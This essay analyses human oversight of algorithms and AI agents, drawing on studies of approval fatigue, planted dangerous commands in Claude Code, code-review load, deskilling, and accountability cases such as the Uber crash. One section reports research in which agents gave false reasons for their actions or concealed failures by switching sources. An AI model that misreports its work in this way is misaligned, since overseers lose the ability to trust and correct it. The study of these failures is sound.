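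People who delegate may have more control than they feel they have. The review of agency and AI also describes an experiment in which commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered others to act than when they acted themselves, even though their orders caused the actions. Similarly, a manager who has an AI assistant write a dismissal letter might feel that the letter is not quite her doing, although it is.

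Defenders of delegation are right that people can keep their agency without doing everything themselves, but the delegated work must still be guided by their reasons. The woman who cares about the forest had a reason for delegating and can compare the draft with her own view. A user who keeps asking for the next message may also have started for a good reason, such as shyness, but after fifty messages she may have no view of her own to compare them with.

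### How to tell control from reassurance

In *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, Hattab (2026) argues that designers should aim to give users causal control and stop judging interfaces by trust and satisfaction. That seems right, but he would measure success by how well and how safely the person and the system perform together, and a system could raise that score by ignoring a user who makes mistakes.

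A more direct test is to disconnect the control for a random half of users, in a trial they have agreed to, and compare the two halves. If the outcomes are the same, the control does nothing. If the outcomes differ but both groups feel equally in control, the control works but users can't tell, so their feelings are no evidence that it will keep working. People have control and some way of noticing its loss only if both the outcomes and the feelings differ. The fake slider made users feel about as much in control as the real one did, so those users had no way of noticing a loss of control.

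People need feedback about the result itself to notice that they are not in control. Hattab cites the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light wrongly showed that a critical valve had closed. The caseworker's green tick is little better, since it confirms only that she clicked.

Describing the system differently doesn't help much. Hattab cites Fernandes and colleagues (2026), who found that AI improved people's performance but made them worse at judging their own understanding, and that presenting the AI as a "teammate" or a "tool" did not fix this.

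Delegation needs a different test, because the person has chosen not to make each decision. One could ask whether the result would have changed if she had wanted something else, whether she could have stopped it in time, and whether she still accepts it once she knows what the system did and left out. The last question is the hardest to use, because someone whose values have shifted over months of advice may sincerely endorse the outcome, and a researcher who sees only her latest conversation can't know whether she would have endorsed it before the advice.

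## Can people supervise AI agents and keep the skill to do so?

Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an AI agent that investigates each mismatch by itself. In the cleaner's case, the agent searches the archive, finds an address for her employer, writes to the payroll department, reads the reply, updates her file, stops her payment and sends her a letter. The caseworker, who could already miss an error in a single recommendation, now has to supervise a chain of actions.

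The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 200 steps per task will make at least one serious mistake in 63% of its tasks (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). An overseer who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce the share of tasks with an uncaught one to about 10%.

Mistakes in a chain of steps can also be harder to trace. Suppose the agent picks the address of another company with a similar name. That company truthfully replies that the cleaner doesn't work there, and the agent stops her payment because she seems to have lost her job without reporting it. Each later step follows sensibly from the one before, so the caseworker would find the mistake only by checking the address.

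She may have little evidence except the agent's own account, such as "contacted employer, who did not confirm employment". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or hid their failure to reach a source by using another. A complete log would help, but it may grow faster than anyone can read it, and few people seem to check what their agents did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

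Stopping the agent may not help either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Even if the office restarts a payment, it can't unsend a letter to the cleaner's landlord.

### Approving each step, or watching and interrupting

Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them widely. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands and tests the results. The developer is both its user and its overseer. Its mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, usually damage her own work, although other people may depend on the program she is writing.

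If the agent asks for permission before every action, the developer is in the loop, but she has to interrupt her own work dozens of times and sees each action in isolation. A request to read a customer file and a later request to upload a report may both look harmless, even if together they would publish the customer's details.

If she lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong, she is on the loop. She can see where the work is heading and correct it early, but only if she is watching. A command that takes a second to run may finish before she has read it.

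Many developers want an agent to check in with them sometimes, but not at every step. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' main worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

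### How agents might push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi claim in a position paper published in August 2026 that the design of current agents makes good oversight difficult. They also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

The paper first criticises current designs for giving the user too many jobs at once. While pursuing her own goal, she also has to grant permissions, check the agent's choices, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences. The screen shows her what the agent is processing, but she needs help understanding the situation and staying alert. Companies tell users to double-check the results but give them few ways to do so. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

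Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired user is more likely to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If training treats her approval as a sign of success, later agents will produce more plans like that, even if nobody intends it, and users will find them harder to question. This fits the finding that people gave above-average ratings to conversations with Claude that risked disempowering them. However, Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it in any agent.

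### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. As with the caseworker, a high approval rate by itself proves little about how well people supervise. A better test is to plant a dangerous command among the safe ones and see whether users reject it.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If an overseer caught mistakes at the overall 13.6% rate, the agent that takes 200 steps would still make an uncaught mistake in 58% of its tasks, compared with 63% if nobody checked.

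The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. If people who click quickly get through more requests, they would make up a larger share of those who reach the fiftieth, and this could explain part of the decline over a session. Even so, these results support the claim about approval fatigue much better than the 97% does.

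Anthropic used them to justify a change to its product. In "auto mode", which became the default for many customers in August 2026, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. But, as with human overrides, the comparison also needs to include how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each refused. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a block. This suggests that auto mode lets most work through, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks are correct.

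Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what.

A developer who switches to auto mode gives up her veto over each action. If she had been approving actions by reflex, she was hardly using that veto, and she gains protection from commands she would never have wanted to run. She still loses the chance to stop an action that is safe by Anthropic's standards but wrong for her project.

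People seem to use the chance to reject an agent's proposal more when the decision is bigger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A developer can compare a plan with what she wants, but to judge a single command she may have to work out what the agent is trying to do. Not every rejection catches an error, since some users change their minds, but users are clearly reading the plans. This may also be why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, even though its own testers were so bad at reviewing commands.

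### Do experienced users supervise better?

A more favourable account, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026, before auto mode became the default), is that people stop approving each step because they have found a better way to supervise. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more of Claude's turns, the periods from when it starts working until it stops. They interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

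Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that overseers don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. This is plausible, because someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, and someone who has watched an agent for months may know when it tends to go wrong.

However, the figures don't establish that, because they are rates per turn, and turns vary in length. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean fewer interruptions per hour than a beginner's 5%. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software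 development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, as showing that users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude are also mixed. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, as one hopes a supervisor would. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

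*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers who watch and interrupt review approval requests less closely. That would fit Anthropic's account if watching catches the problems that approval used to catch, but would mean weaker supervision if it doesn't. To find out, researchers would have to plant a dangerous action in a running session and count how many of the people watching stop it in time.

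Agents can also stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent has some sign that it might be wrong. But the benefits agent that wrote to the wrong company got a clear answer to its question, so it would have had no obvious reason to ask the caseworker.

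### Twice as much code, and who reads it

Developers can also check an agent's work after it has finished. They normally submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

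One study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although the more cautious estimate attributes a rise of about 50% to AI. The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, as did the share that undid earlier changes. One could conclude that the company got twice the work without losing quality or control.

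However, the review records show that the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because it had grown, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages of a growing total can be misleading, so it helps to convert them into numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares still held in early 2025, the totals are roughly these:

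| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went through without human review.

The flat merge rate doesn't show whether this matters, because a reviewer who approves everything also keeps the merge rate high. The share of changes that developers undo is better evidence, but it only covers faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, and found no significant difference. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but accept that slower damage is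 possible.

The automated reviewers may have caught many faults. If so, quality could stay the same while people understood less and less of their own program, and none of these measures would show that loss of understanding. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see different results.

Pull requests written with AI were no less likely to get a human review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. The problem seems to be the amount of code rather than reviewers trusting AI-written code too readily.

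*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports similar evidence. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among people who ran many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by colleagues fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% later, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most AI-assisted changes closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

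### Bainbridge's ironies

People who no longer write or read most of the code may also become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

An operator in an automated plant has to monitor the system and take over if it fails, which requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. But physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring the system may have become a beginner again. She also has to take over at a particularly bad time, when a problem has just exceeded what the automation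 can handle. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

In the benefits office, an agent might settle 950 of every 1,000 claims and pass the 50 most unusual to the caseworker. She could probably handle them at first, because she has learned from years of ordinary payslips what normal wages look like, so she would recognise a December wage paid in November. A colleague who joined after the agent arrived would see only the 50 unusual claims and have less chance to learn what normal wages look like.

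Shneiderman conceded that deskilling was an open problem for his framework. Bainbridge explained how it could happen, but not how fast people lose their skills or whether the skill of judging a payslip fades in the same way as that of steadying a chemical process.

### What happens to doctors who get used to AI?

The best-known recent evidence comes from endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, some before AI became a routine part of their work and some after. Sánchez reports that the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

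A six-point drop is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is uncertain because the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed. The patients examined without AI in the later period may also have been less likely to have adenomas, for example if doctors preferred to use AI on the patients they worried about most.

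A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
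| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover when they stop using it. That would suggest the loss is not permanent, but it would be less reassuring for overseers, who keep working with the system they oversee.

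The Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss of skill either. Its 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, and the lower end would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and the group had been gaining experience throughout. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

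Early training with AI may even help. In a retrospective study of only six doctors, endoscopists trained with computer-aided detection later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

None of these studies tests supervision of an agent. An endoscopist using AI still moves the camera and looks at the bowel herself, so she gets more practice than a developer whose agent writes the whole program. But finding growths unaided is a different skill from noticing that a machine has made a mistake.

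The experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) come closer to testing that second skill. Spatola reports that people relied more and more on a system that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. They may have got into the habit of trusting the system rather than lost the ability to spot errors, and a habit may be easier to undo.

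Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on weaker evidence for their claim that overseers lose their abilities. This includes developers' own reports that reviewing an agent's work is stultifying. It also includes a study that found less connectivity in people's brains while they wrote essays with AI, which doesn't show that they became worse at judging essays afterwards. The planted commands and the review records support their claim about design much better. Overseeing agents may well make people worse at it, but so far this is a reasonable suspicion, backed by a few studies of other tasks.

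### How to keep overseers alert and in practice

The paper proposes six groups of remedies.

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own view first or answering the question "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Decision design saves their attention for actions that need judgement. The agent might finish a logical unit of work and present it all for one review, while software checks the rest.
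- Behavioural monitoring tests whether they are still paying attention. An employer can check whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay level, or plant known errors, which the paper calls canaries.
- Training and exercises include regularly doing the work without AI, and learning to notice when one's own attention is slipping.
- Workload and scheduling measures include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long-running jobs.
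- Role design gives the job to people who know the subject and don't benefit from approving, and removes targets that reward volume.

Decision design has the most direct support, because users push back on plans far more often than on single commands. It also suits the developers who asked for check-ins at milestones. Friction is less certain to help. Judging before seeing the advice did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Friction also requires more effort from someone who may already be too tired. Breaks, rotation and canaries don't depend on that person's judgement at that moment.

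Anthropic's experiment showed that canaries work well as a measurement, but using them every day has risks. Overseers could become good at spotting the kinds of error their employer plants and no better at spotting others. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff instead of to help them.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Developers who reject plans and let routine commands through may already be adapting.

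Practice without AI is the most direct answer to Bainbridge, though nobody has established how much an agent's overseer needs. If an agent doubles a developer's output, working without it one day in twenty reduces her total by only 2.5%. But she produces half as much as usual on that day, so if her company counts merged pull requests, she has a reason to skip the practice.

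## If individual oversight often fails, what should be done?

Even with breaks, practice and fewer cases, overseers might still be unable to do what the law expects of them. Green thinks this is usually the case in government. He finds that when people override algorithms, they mostly make the decisions worse. Partly on this basis, he argues that governments should stop relying on individual overseers to make algorithms safe.

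### What 41 policies expect of overseers

Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them into three approaches.

Twenty of the policies Green reviewed restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The GDPR does this, and Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have similar laws. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision. Green objects that governments already involve a person in most high-stakes decisions, so the restriction doesn't apply to the cases that people protest about. An agency can also avoid the restriction by having someone sign off on the decision. The right to reconsideration puts the burden on a person whom the decision has already harmed, and who may not know about the right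 or have the means to use it.

Another 14 documents emphasise discretion. Canada, for instance, requires a human to have the final say on federal decisions that are likely to have a high impact. Allegheny County claimed that the child welfare tool it was using had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Its call screeners did resist many faulty scores, but Green considers them an exception.

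The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Green replies that most officials can already disagree but tend to do it badly. He also cites studies in which explanations failed to help people use predictions well, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

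He doubts that better design can fully solve this. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. They also want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the overseer, without saying how much of each. If the caseworker rejects 50 recommendations, her manager could praise her for treating people as individuals or criticise her for treating them unequally.

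Green's conclusion applies better to predictions than to facts an overseer can look up, such as the date of the cleaner's wages. His argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence that a particular kind of oversight works, but not to assume that none does.

### How a safeguard can do harm

Green argues that requiring ineffective overseers does harm beyond wasting money, because it makes governments more willing to adopt bad algorithms. Legislators who worry that a risk score is biased may accept it once they hear that a judge has the final say, even though the judge does little to correct the bias.

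Green says that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it regularly, they should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. A possible exception is a system that is right about ordinary cases but wrong about unusual ones that staff can easily recognise. Staff and the system could then do better together than either would alone, but someone would have to show that staff do recognise the unusual cases.

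Relying on overseers also lets an agency describe the same algorithm in two ways. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of software that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When people criticised the software, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Even perfect human oversight would not help if the use of an AI system is itself unjust. Many critics of police facial recognition would object to it even if it never misidentified anyone, because the police could then watch people more effectively. Reliable human checks would also make the technology harder to oppose.

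Individual oversight can also put the blame on the wrong people. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer would have to reject 24 out of 25 matches. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, but Green argues that the chief and the companies, who had chosen to put the system into use, were more responsible.

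### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses this as a metaphor for people who operate automated systems. Elish describes how an operator with limited control can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so two fairly junior pilots had to fly the plane themselves. They had spent most of their hours in planes where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them pulled the nose up so far that the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

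The nose was soon so high that the computer classed the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but each time a pilot did it, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

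American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

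Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

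### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It registered that a collision was imminent with only 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and had left such emergencies to the driver.

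Vasquez could prevent a crash only by watching the road continuously while the car did all the driving. The car approached Herzberg at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second. By a rough calculation, if Vasquez had seen Herzberg when the sensors detected her, she would have had more than 100 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60. When the software registered the danger, little more than 20 metres remained, which the car would cover before Vasquez could brake.

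Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest.

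But Uber had made Vasquez's inattention both more likely and more dangerous. It had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked whether they were watching the road. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, most of them minor. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company (Insurance Journal, 2019).

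Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car alone.

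Both of them had a point, because Vasquez did something wrong, but it is hard to believe that she was the only person whose decisions deserved a prosecutor's attention. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly.

### Someone to blame or someone to ask?

Blaming people for what they can't control is unfair because they could not have avoided the blame by behaving better. If a caseworker has two minutes per case and a proper check takes ten, some errors will get past her however hard she works. Disciplining her for the cleaner's case would punish her for being unlucky in which files had errors.

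Disciplining the caseworker also does little to prevent the next mistake. Suppose the software's errors cost claimants £500,000 a year in missed rent, debts and evictions, and fixing it would cost the office £50,000. If the office can discipline a caseworker and pay nothing, it has no financial reason to fix the software. Making it bear even a fifth of the claimants' losses would change that, because the fix would then save it money.

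The reply is that the people affected need someone to question. Elish herself says it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. The cleaner can phone and ask what happened if she has a caseworker's name, but she may spend hours on hold if she has only the name of a department.

That is a good reason to give her a name, but answering questions is different from taking the blame. The cleaner also needs a way to question whoever chose to compare incomes monthly, since the caseworker can't explain that choice. Green would reduce operators' share of the blame, without making them immune, if the agency should not have used the algorithm or had no good reason to think anyone could oversee it.

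### Which humans does "human-centred" mean?

The head of the office, the caseworker and the cleaner are all human, so we can't tell from the label "human-centred" whose interests the software serves. A screen that helps the caseworker finish sooner benefits her and the office's budget, but the cleaner may still lose her rent money.

Several recent critics think this vagueness is a serious fault. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) uses the work of the philosopher Michel Foucault to examine 20 texts on human-centred AI. Foucault argued that our idea of "the human" took shape only around the end of the eighteenth century, when people became both the ones studying and the thing studied, and that history could have gone differently. If so, somebody has to choose which idea of the human to design around, because designers can't simply discover what humans are. Whoever chooses has some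 power over everyone that idea doesn't fit.

Ryan also challenges the assumption that more human control over AI will reduce harmful bias. The evidence is mixed. American judges widened racial gaps when they departed from risk scores, while call screeners in Allegheny County narrowed one.

Tanja Kubes of the Free University of Berlin makes a sociological version of the critique in *Dismantling Human-Centred AI* (2025). She calls the current frameworks Eurocentric in their assumptions about knowledge. She also argues that human-centred AI mostly reacts to harms and does little about their structural causes, and proposes a feminist framework that would address both (Kubes's abstract). In the benefits office, a monthly comparison of incomes will go wrong most often for people whose pay is irregular, such as cleaners, agency staff and seasonal workers. A better screen might help the caseworker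 correct these errors one at a time, but people with irregular pay would still need corrections month after month that people with steady salaries would not.

*Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that prominent texts in the field tend to treat the human as universal and as an individual. It draws on Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political. On that view, the cleaner is also a citizen entitled to help decide how the office treats people like her, and on-screen settings can't give her that role.

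These critiques are mostly about concepts, and they don't show that another label would have led to better systems. They are also a little unfair to Shneiderman, who asked for redress and independent oversight as well as good interfaces. But they give buyers a useful question to ask about any product described as human-centred: what will the people who never use it be able to do?

### Evidence first, then public approval

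Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to pass two stages before it could use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, which requires rigorous tests and openness about the code and data.

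- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely by itself.
- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people should decide without it unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

The benefits office would have to separate two tasks in its system. Comparing two income figures takes almost no discretion, but deciding whether to stop someone's rent money while the office finds out why the figures differ takes a good deal. The office might therefore have the system keep comparing the figures but no longer recommend stopping payments. Green considers this kind of tool, which supports a decision without recommending one, worth further study.

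An agency that wants people to work with the algorithm must also show that they can. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The office could give caseworkers 1,000 old cases with known right answers to decide with and without the software, at the pace it intends to set. If caseworkers made 90 errors alone and 115 with the software, the office should not adopt it. After adoption, the office would keep checking how staff use the software, for instance by looking for racial patterns in their overrides.

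In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead adapt the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and must explain how its final version responds to them.

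Green's proposal would require the agency to show that human oversight works before using the system in cases like the cleaner's. At present, critics have to show that oversight is failing, often without access to the records.

Green's default for the mixed cases is open to dispute, however. He accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials, yet he would have officials decide without them until research supports combining the two. If caseworkers make more mistakes than the software, claimants suffer from those mistakes while the research is done. Green could reply that one flaw in an algorithm can affect thousands of people at once, but so can officials' prejudices, as he knows from the judges. A fair test therefore has to measure how well the office decides both with and without the algorithm.

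### Could institutions rubber-stamp too?

A council can approve a report without reading it, just as a caseworker can approve a recommendation without checking it. IEEE Spectrum reports that Arizona had a committee and two state agencies that might have supervised Uber's tests, but NTSB investigators learned that none of them had collected safety information from self-driving car companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and that experts review each plan. This closely resembles Green's first stage. By the time of the report, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had not set up such a process.

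Review can also become less thorough as work grows, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied in 2026. The company was reviewing individual changes, not whole systems, but a council that receives more and more reports could have the same problem.

Institutions do have one advantage over individual overseers. They can spread the time needed for a careful review across many decisions. If the benefits office makes 60,000 decisions a year, a 100-hour review of the whole system takes six seconds per decision, compared with ten minutes for a proper check of one file. An agency without enough time to check every file could still review the system thoroughly.

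A thorough review can still miss the cleaner's problem. If the test cases all came from spring and summer, none would involve an employer who paid December's wages in November. The software's accuracy may also drop after the council has voted. The doctors in the 2026 heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice such a drop, which is a reason to have someone monitor results across many cases. That person also needs the power to suspend the system. Ofqual's advisory group could examine the exam algorithm but could not change how Ofqual applied it.

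Green's objection that a safeguard can legitimise a bad system could also apply to his own proposal of public approval. A cleaner who works evenings can't easily attend a council meeting, and most people who do attend will never claim a housing allowance. To save money, a majority might knowingly approve software that wrongly stops some claimants' payments. The office could then say that the public had agreed, which would be a stronger defence than pointing to a caseworker.

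He accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to secure robust public participation. While the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, he notes, 62 civil society groups asked it to ban certain uses of AI, but its proposal permitted most of them. He also describes the Cambridge procedure but does not report whether it has led to better decisions. If agencies must prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, they should have to prove the same of public review.

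### What each option would give the caseworker and the cleaner

The main options protect different people at different times.

| Option | What the caseworker could do | What the cleaner could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-resourced overseers | Read the file and act on it | Hope that she reads it correctly | The office cuts the staff again |
| Audits | Report patterns, if the auditors ask her | Little about her own case | Nobody has to act on the findings |
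| Appeal rights | Less, since others can reverse her | Show her payslips and get a ruling | The ruling comes after the rent is due |
| Public approval | Object to an unworkable job in advance | Comment alongside everyone else | The council approves without scrutiny |
| Not using the system | Decide for herself | Hope that she decides well | People make their own errors |
| Full automation | Nothing | Appeal, if she has the right | One flaw harms thousands |

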